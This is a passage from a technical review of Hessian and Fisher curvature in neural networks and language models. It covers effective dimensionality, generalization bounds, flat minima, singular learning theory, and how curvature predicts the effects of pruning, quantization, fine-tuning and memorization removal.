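1/s = 2(n − 1)λᵢ + α.

Directions with an eigenvalue far below α/(2(n − 1)) therefore keep nearly all the noise of the prior and add almost nothing to the divergence. Stiffer directions add to it only in proportion to the logarithm of their curvature. Yang and colleagues define an effective dimensionality as the number of eigenvalues above this threshold, a version of MacKay's count in which each direction counts as either 0 or 1. *Learning Capacity* (2023) interprets the bound to mean that the training data strongly constrain only this many combinations of weights.

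They trained networks on 55,000 images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A network with two hidden layers of 600 units had about 0.8 million weights and an effective dimensionality of 2,429, or 0.3% of the number of weights. The quantities Mao gives for this network imply a divergence of at most about 7,700. The stiff directions contribute 2,200 of this and the sloppy tail 1,300. The remaining 4,300 come from the distance between the initial and the trained weights, so a sloppier spectrum would not remove the largest part. The noise raises the loss by at most 0.023, and the theorem then gives a bound of about 0.29. With equal eigenvalues, the divergence would have been in the hundreds of thousands and the bound above 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

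For a smaller network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues report a bound of 0.32, which is 3.6 times the noisy copies' actual test error of about 0.089. Guessing would give an error of 0.5, so the bound rules out chance performance, but it is much too loose to choose between two good networks. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had obtained a bound of 0.161 by optimizing the posterior numerically. Yang and colleagues' advance was to derive a similar kind of bound from a formula based on the spectrum, without that optimization. A strict guarantee, however, requires the measured training error of the noisy copies instead of the quadratic estimate.

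A prior that allows more movement along directions that are stiff at the start of training can tighten the bound, because moving the weights in those directions then adds less to it. Yang and colleagues justify such priors by observing that training takes place mainly in the non-sloppy subspace of the Fisher matrix. This subspace can have thousands of dimensions, so their observation is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that updates in the top two or ten directions make no lasting progress.

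Their experiment with synthetic inputs also tested generalization. All the networks fitted their training examples perfectly, but they did poorly on new examples when the inputs had nearly equal variances in every direction and much better when the variances fell quickly from one direction to the next. The sloppy inputs may simply have made the task easier, though. In another experiment, Mao replaced a growing share of the digit labels with random ones. The gap between training and test performance rose from 0.014 with no random labels to 0.263 with 60%, while the spectrum became less sloppy and its top eigenvalues grew. This is the direction the bound predicts, but the spectrum was that of the "empirical Fisher", which also reflects gradient noise.

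### Do flat minima generalize better?

The idea that flat minima generalize better is older than these bounds. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces it to Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Zemel and to a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who connected flatness with short descriptions. At a flat minimum, one can round the weights coarsely without raising the loss, so they take fewer bits to store. A hundredfold drop in curvature saves about 3.3 bits per direction. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber warned that flatness alone does not guarantee a short description.

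*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates two claims that are often made together, though either could be true without the other. The first is that flatter minima generalize better, and the second is that gradient descent tends to find minima with a large volume around them, which are usually flat.

The evidence for the first claim looked strong for a while. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the interest in flat minima to a 2017 finding by Nitish Keskar and colleagues that larger batches tended to produce both sharper minima and larger errors on new data. In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared many possible predictors of generalization across thousands of convolutional networks and found that measures based on sharpness correlated with it best.

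Later results gave less support to the link between sharpness and generalization. One objection is that rescaling a ReLU network changes its sharpness but not its predictions. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also reports that a 2023 study of modern architectures found that sharpness may not correlate strongly with generalization, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* cites experiments in which flatter minima appeared to generalize worse. The earlier correlations may therefore reflect the architectures and training settings used.

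In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found one reason why a good solution can be sharp. In synthetic classification tasks, tighter boundaries between classes could increase sharpness even when the network classified new examples perfectly. For example, suppose a classifier with one input has log-odds k(x − t), where t is the position of the boundary and k is its steepness, and the inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 around t. The curvature along t is the average of k²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and this is almost exactly k if the boundary is steep. If the true boundary is at t, the loss on new examples is about 1.6/k. Making a steep boundary ten times steeper therefore cuts the loss to about a tenth and increases the curvature along t about tenfold.

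The variance calculation suggests a better measure than sharpness. With N examples, random errors in the data move the fitted parameters along eigendirection i by a distance with variance 1/(Nλᵢ). On new data this raises the loss by ½λᵢ × 1/(Nλᵢ) = 1/(2N) on average. On the training data, the fitted parameters have a lower loss than the true ones by the same amount. Because the eigenvalue cancels, each direction adds about 1/N to the gap between test and training loss, whether it is fairly stiff or extremely stiff. A direction adds less only if the data constrain it so weakly that the prior mostly determines the fitted value.

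*Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) proposes a soft rank of the Hessian, a count similar to the effective number of parameters. Suppose the data constrain 10 directions 10,000 times more strongly than the prior in one model, and 1,000 directions 100 times more strongly in another. The eigenvalues have the same sum in both models, and the first model is 100 times as sharp. But the first has about 10 effective parameters and the second about 990, so the sharper model should have a much smaller generalization gap.

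Shoham and Mor-Yosef show that the soft rank captures the expected gap if the network is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and if neither its errors nor its confidence is correlated with the derivatives of its outputs. For uncalibrated networks, they use the Takeuchi information criterion, which accounts for how the gradients vary across examples, and they report reliable estimates as long as the network is not overly confident. This restriction is serious because a classifier trained to almost zero loss is nearly certain about its training examples, so a low eigenvalue may reflect confidence instead of a lack of constraint.

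Other predictors do not use the curvature of the loss. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from a related Bayesian quantity, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Computing the score requires only the weights W of the last layer. With the best choice of prior, it is a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The score correlated strongly with test accuracy among image classifiers and among the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. Within such a family of models, size alone predicts much of the accuracy, so ranking models of equal size is a harder test.

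### When the quadratic count fails

Counting eigenvalues assumes that the loss is quadratic near its minimum, except along directions that are exactly flat. Consider the two-weight network with output w₁w₂x, trained to output zero. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

L = w₁²w₂².

At the origin every second derivative is zero, so the count of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues is zero. Yet the loss rises along every line through the origin except the two axes.

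Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the count of eigenvalues with a measurement of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a minimum whose excess loss is below ε. For a quadratic loss with d positive eigenvalues, this region is an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). In general, as ε goes to zero,

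V(ε) ∝ ε^Λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent Λ is the local learning coefficient (usually written λ), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Each direction with positive curvature contributes ½ to Λ, and an exactly flat direction contributes nothing. A direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, because the width of the low-loss region along it shrinks as ε^(1/4).

For L = w₁²w₂², let both weights lie between −1 and 1. The excess loss is below ε where |w₁w₂| is below √ε, a cross-shaped region along the two axes. In the quadrant where both weights are positive, its area is √ε plus the integral of √ε/w₁ from w₁ = √ε to 1. Multiplying by four gives

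V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The exponent is therefore ½ and the multiplicity is 2. The table compares this area with the areas for an ordinary minimum and for a loss with one free direction.

| Tolerance ε | w₁² + w₂² (Λ = 1) | w₁² (Λ = ½) | w₁²w₂² (Λ = ½, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00031 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000031 | 0.004 | 0.032 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000000031 | 0.0004 | 0.0041 |

The point w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 also has zero loss, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Half the number of positive eigenvalues is ½, the correct coefficient. This count fails only at the origin, where the two lines of perfect solutions cross. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) deals with such crossings in larger models, because a formula that holds at ordinary points can give values far from the known ones at singular points.

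The coefficient plays the same role as half the number of parameters in ordinary statistics. In Bayesian learning from n examples, the leading term of the expected excess loss on new data is Λ/n, which for d well-determined directions is the d/(2n) derived above. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove a corresponding result for description length. If some setting of the model reproduces the process behind the data, there is a code that transmits the model and the data together and whose length exceeds the shortest possible by about Λ ln n.

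*Patterning* (2026) explains that, among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian inference gives more probability to the one with the lower coefficient Λ. With n examples, the probability near a solution is proportional to n^(−Λ), ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, so with a million examples a difference of 1 in Λ changes the odds by a factor of about a million. But an optimizer does not draw weights from a Bayesian posterior, so the theory does not establish that training also leads to solutions with lower Λ.

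Unlike sharpness, the coefficient stays the same under every smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes. Such a change multiplies small volumes near the minimum by a factor that goes neither to zero nor to infinity, which changes the constant in front of the power of ε but not the exponent. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network therefore cannot change the coefficient.

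### Measuring the coefficient in language models

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large transformer, so researchers estimate Λ by sampling. They draw weights w near the trained weights w* with probability proportional to

e^(−nβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where β sets how strongly a high loss is penalized and γ how tightly the samples stay near w*. The estimate is the average excess loss of the samples, multiplied by nβ. On a quadratic loss, the variance along eigendirection i is 1/(nβλᵢ + γ), so the estimate is

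½ Σ nβλᵢ/(nβλᵢ + γ).

This is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, with γ as the prior precision. So if the samples stay where the loss is quadratic, the estimate adds no information beyond the Hessian's eigenvalues.

Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Over a large range of checkpoints, models with a higher estimated coefficient needed finer rounding of their weights to keep the loss within a fixed tolerance, and a linear fit had an R² of 0.98. They regard this as an independent check on the estimates, but caution that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

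Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, raise a more basic doubt. In Pythia-1B, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the samples were held closer to the trained weights, the results reflected little besides the term with γ. Estimates from such a sampler therefore describe the loss far from the trained weights, well outside the region that defines Λ. They are still useful for predicting the effect of coarse rounding, perhaps because it also moves the weights a long way.

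Ji and colleagues therefore kept their samples inside a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. They gave the model strings of nested brackets and scored its predictions of the closing ones. They perturbed the model's 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks one at a time, at 154 checkpoints. Inside the region, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. For the smallest perturbations they highlight, about 2.5% of a typical weight, the average excess loss differed from the quadratic prediction by a median of 0.04%. The fourth-order correction to the estimated coefficient was similarly small. For perturbations that leave this model's predictions nearly unchanged, the estimated coefficient is therefore very close to half the effective number of parameters, and the distinctive part of singular learning theory adds little.

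The estimate also did not converge to a single value. When Ji and colleagues raised the ratio of nβ to γ a hundredfold, from 10⁴ to 10⁶, the estimate's quadratic part grew about sixteenfold, because the spectrum has no gap and more directions kept crossing the threshold. With a strictly sloppy spectrum, it would have grown only logarithmically. The sixteenfold growth corresponds to a power law with a density exponent of about 1.6, which lies between the values near 1 for ResNet-20 and near 2 for the language model that Meterez and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough, since Ji and colleagues measured single components in units of typical weight size and on a very narrow kind of text.

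At the final checkpoint, removing components with higher estimated coefficients tended to change the predictions more. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

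## Pruning, quantizing and fine-tuning as tests of the picture

Engineers often change a network after training it, by deleting weights, rounding them to a few bits, or training further on a new task. If sloppy directions matter as little as their curvature suggests, large changes along them should barely raise the loss, and we should be able to use the Hessian to predict how much any given change will raise it.

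### Removing one weight

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived such a forecast around 1990 for pruning, which means setting weights to zero. Deleting weight i moves it from wᵢ to zero, a step of −wᵢ. If the other weights stay fixed and the network is at a minimum, the quadratic approximation gives

ΔL ≈ ½hᵢᵢwᵢ²,

where hᵢᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. A large weight can therefore be cheap to delete if its curvature is low. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves hᵢᵢwᵢ² unchanged, whereas it changes a ranking by size.

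Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 free parameters. They predicted the effect of many deletions by adding up the increases in loss predicted for each one. Predicted and actual loss agreed for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters, and then diverged. They attributed the divergence to the neglected cross terms between weights, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the larger size of the weights deleted later, for which the quadratic approximation is worse. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no change in performance.

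Retraining helps because the remaining weights can compensate. A few years later, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, calculated the best compensation directly. They looked for the step δ that minimizes ½δᵀHδ while moving weight i by −wᵢ. At the best step, the slope Hδ must be zero for every weight that is free to move, so Hδ has only one nonzero entry, in position i. The step δ is therefore a multiple of column i of H⁻¹, and the condition on weight i fixes the multiple. The cost is

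ΔL ≈ wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

In the two-parameter example with curvatures 100 and 0.01, suppose the best value of a is 1. Deleting a while b stays fixed raises the loss by 25. The diagonal entries of H and H⁻¹ are both about 50, so if b is adjusted to compensate, the loss rises by only 0.01, which is 2,500 times smaller. The adjustment raises b by almost exactly 1, which keeps the sum a + b close to its best-fit value. Deleting a weight by itself usually moves the parameters partly along stiff directions, and adjusting the other weights turns this into a movement along sloppy ones.

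Hassibi and Stork report that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they studied. In one, a nine-weight network computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one with the smallest ½hᵢᵢwᵢ², left the network unable to solve the task even after retraining. Their own method deleted a different weight and adjusted the rest, and the error stayed at zero.

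### Rounding the weights of a language model

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so nearly every weight has to change. GPTQ, a widely used method from Elias Frantar and colleagues, applies the Hassibi–Stork correction to rounding.

It relies on a chain of simplifications that *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) sets out. The loss is quadratic, the gradient is zero, and each layer has its own block of the Hessian. If a layer's weight matrix changes by D, the loss then rises by

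½ tr(B D A Dᵀ).

Here A is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x, and B describes how sharply the loss responds to the layer's outputs. As *On the Importance of a Multi-Scale Calibration for Quantization* (2026) explains, GPTQ replaces B with the identity matrix. This leaves half the average of |Dx|², the squared change in the layer's outputs. Computing A requires only a sample of text and no gradients, but the method treats all of a layer's outputs as equally important.

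GPTQ rounds the weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the columns not yet rounded to compensate. The formula is the same as for pruning, with the rounding error in place of the deleted weight. Take two inputs with unit variance and a correlation of 0.99, and suppose rounding changes the first weight by 0.1. This change alone raises the loss by 0.005. Moving the second weight by 0.099 in the opposite direction reduces that increase to 0.0001. The second weight then has to be rounded as well, and a column near the end has few others left to compensate for its error.

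### Many small changes add up

A single sloppy direction can absorb a large change, but rounding moves a network along all of its directions at once. Take a million directions, each with a curvature of 10⁻⁶, and move the parameters by 1 along each. One such move costs 0.0000005. Together they cost

½ × 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ × 1² = 0.5.

If a language model's loss rises by 0.5, the geometric mean of the probability it gives the correct next token falls by about 39%.

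For plain rounding to values a distance q apart, the errors are spread roughly evenly between −q/2 and q/2, with variance q²/12. If the errors of different weights are unrelated, the cross terms average out and the expected cost is

(q²/24) × the sum of all the eigenvalues.

How well a network tolerates rounding therefore depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, not on sharpness. How much the sloppy directions contribute to that sum depends on the shape of the spectrum. In a strictly sloppy spectrum, the eigenvalues in the top factor of ten supply about 90% of the sum. The sloppy directions contribute much more if the kth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, as is roughly true in the language model that Meterez and colleagues measured. If that law held for all 168 million directions, the 10,000 stiffest would supply only half of the sum, and the rest would come from directions that each contribute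 very little.

### Where the quadratic forecast breaks down

*BARQ* (2026) bounds the error in a forecast of this kind and separates three possible sources: a nonzero gradient, an incorrect curvature matrix, and terms of third and higher order. Small steps are guaranteed to control only the higher-order terms.

In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to 4 bits. The loss rose by 0.100, but the quadratic approximation had predicted a rise of only 0.0009 from the gradient term and a fall of 0.00006 from the curvature term. They concluded that rounding takes the weights outside the small region where the approximation is valid. To check this, they moved the weights only a fraction of the way towards their rounded values.

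| Fraction of the way | Gradient term | Actual rise in loss | Remainder ÷ fraction² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000181 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.000045 | 0.00027 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.000089 | 0.00100 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.00089 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

The last column is the actual rise minus the gradient term, divided by the square of the fraction. It would be constant if the loss were exactly quadratic, and it changes by less than 10% over a hundredfold range of distances. So the loss along this line is nearly quadratic all the way to the rounded weights, and the estimated curvature is about 1,500 times too small. The estimate also has the wrong sign, because Hu and colleagues put a minus sign in front of an average of squares in their formula for the Hessian.

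Averaging may explain the missing factor. The curvature estimate used outer products of gradients, a version of the "empirical Fisher". If each gradient is an average over a passage of T tokens, and the tokens' gradients are nearly unrelated, the outer product is about T times too small. Passages of one or two thousand tokens would be enough to explain the gap.

Hu and colleagues also concluded that layers are interdependent, because the increases in loss from rounding each layer separately do not add up to the increase from rounding them all. But the 16 separate increases add up to 0.093, which is 93% of the total. This is compatible with the strong coupling between layers in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, because the two tests measure different things. If the rounding errors in two layers are unrelated, the term linking them in the loss is as likely to be negative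 as positive, so these terms mostly cancel. In a Hessian-vector product, the same links add to the squared length instead of cancelling. Treating layers separately can therefore work well for estimating the average increase in loss from rounding and still give badly wrong curvature for a step that changes many layers in a coordinated way.

### Protecting an old task

Fine-tuning, further training on a narrower task, makes exactly such coordinated steps. It often damages abilities that the network had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ from a minimum of the old loss, the old loss rises by about

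½|Δ|²κ,

where κ is the curvature of the old loss along Δ. A network can avoid forgetting by staying close to its old weights or by moving only where the old loss is flat.

In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues turned this into a training method called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns the new task, it minimizes

new loss + (μ/2) Σ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θ* is the old setting, Fᵢᵢ is the diagonal entry of the old task's Fisher matrix for parameter i, and μ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty is strong for parameters that the old task needs and weak for the others. Suppose that the new loss has a curvature of 1 along some parameter and its minimum is a distance d away. With μ = 1, the parameter covers 1% of that distance if its old curvature is 100, and 99% if it is 0.01.

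Keeping only the diagonal has the same drawback as in pruning. In the two-parameter example both diagonal entries are about 50, so a move of 1 along the sloppy direction incurs a penalty of 25, although it would raise the old task's loss by only 0.005. Along the stiff direction the penalty is half of what it should be. The method therefore blocks some harmless changes and penalizes some harmful ones too little.

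Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the quadratic forecast. They pretrained language models with 60 million parameters on 12 to 192 billion tokens of web text, fine-tuned them on computer code, and compared the rise in the original loss with ½ΔᵀHΔ for the actual update Δ. The forecast was accurate for small fine-tuning learning rates. At larger rates it was usually too high, and the gap was wider for models that had trained on more tokens. Here the error does seem to come from how far the weights moved, probably because cross-entropy grows only linearly with the scores once a prediction is badly wrong, while the quadratic keeps getting steeper.

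### Catastrophic overtraining

Longer pretraining improves a language model but can make it more easily damaged by later changes to its weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a science test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. They called this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model within the same 3 trillion tokens. In smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights also did more damage after longer pretraining, as one would expect if curvature had risen.

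In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (April 2026), Rofin, Varre and Flammarion proposed that the learning rate is responsible, both during fine-tuning and before it. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on a set of assistant conversations. After 20 warm-up steps, they kept the learning rate constant and trained until the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving, or for at most 30,000 steps. They measured forgetting by averaging accuracy across six multiple-choice tests of general ability.

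All the models lost some general ability. Among runs with the same fine-tuning loss, those with higher learning rates lost more, and their internal activations turned further away from those of the original model. Rofin and colleagues argue that distance cannot explain the gap, because runs with equal loss have moved equally far with respect to the new task. This argument doesn't hold for distance in the weights, because two runs can reach the same fine-tuning loss and still be far apart along directions that are sloppy for the new task. Some of those directions may be stiff for the old one.

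They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight at pretraining checkpoints of five models, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after. They call this an estimate of sharpness, and it closely tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue in a model with 14 million parameters. By the quadratic formula, though, the average divergence is half the noise variance times the sum of all the Fisher eigenvalues, the same sum that determines the effect of rounding.

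Two of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. This fits the edge of stability, where a lower learning rate allows more curvature. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining.

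The timing suggests a causal link, but their one direct test did not support it. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without a falling learning rate, and sharpness drifted slightly down in nearly the same way in both runs. The runs were short and used different data from the original pretraining, so the result does not rule out a causal link, but they do not claim to have shown one.

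Quantization gives independent evidence. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) applied GPTQ to checkpoints of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, the damage from quantization stayed roughly constant through trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate at various points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The damage after the drop was about the same each time, which suggests that the drop in learning rate matters more than the amount of data.

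Springer and colleagues' small models complicate this, because the learning rate fell to zero in all of them and those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. However, the rate followed a cosine curve, declining gradually over the whole run, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. Those extra steps could explain part of the difference in fragility.

Watts and colleagues provide the best causal evidence, since they varied the learning rate directly. Higher peak rates lowered the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning and reduced forgetting, even when they made the original model worse. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5% led to less forgetting.

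They got similar benefits from sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that takes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights and so favours flat regions. With it, fine-tuning the most heavily pretrained 60-million-parameter model on code raised the original loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, for the same fine-tuning loss. They also used it to train a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on its last 50 billion tokens. This reduced forgetting after training on mathematics by 31% and the damage from 4-bit rounding by 40%, but it did not reduce forgetting after training on a music data set.

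### Memorized text and low curvature

All these tests measure damage as an average over many inputs. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed low-curvature components from trained models and looked at which abilities suffered. They used the Kronecker approximation to each layer's curvature, which pairs each eigenvector for the activations with each eigenvector for the backpropagated errors. Each pair defines a component of the weights. They kept the stiffest components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

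They did this in three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B. The model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. Its average loss on other text rose by about 0.18. The table shows how much performance remained on various kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
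| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The losses could be very specific. On one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy also fell more on rarer facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

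Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier that had learned random labels for a tenth of its training images. Before the edit, the classifier gave the false label for 82% of those images. Afterward, it did so for 3.5%, usually giving the true label instead. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%.

These results are compatible with earlier findings that the loss on a single memorized example is unusually sharp, because the Hessian is an average over inputs. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 for one input in a million and zero for all the others. Its average curvature is 0.0001, so it looks sloppy. Moving the weights by 1 along it raises the average loss by only 0.00005, but raises the loss on that one input by 50. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 for every input is a hundred times stiffer on average, yet the same move raises the loss on each input by only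 0.005. Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of individual examples largely cancel in the average, but the Fisher curvatures used here are never negative, so averaging dilutes them instead of cancelling them.

It is less clear how much the edit's effect depends on curvature. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which doesn't require measuring curvature, suppressed recitation about as well and raised the average loss slightly less. The curvature-based edit did better in the image classifier and, on famous quotations, in a smaller language model. The edit also ranks components by curvature alone, whereas the pruning formula would multiply each curvature by the square of the component's size.

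It is also unclear why the edit makes the model worse at arithmetic. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may compute them with precise mechanisms that few other inputs use. Either would give low average curvature. OLMo 2's training text is public, so one could check whether the sums the model still gets right after the edit are those that appear most often in that text, as the results for facts would suggest.
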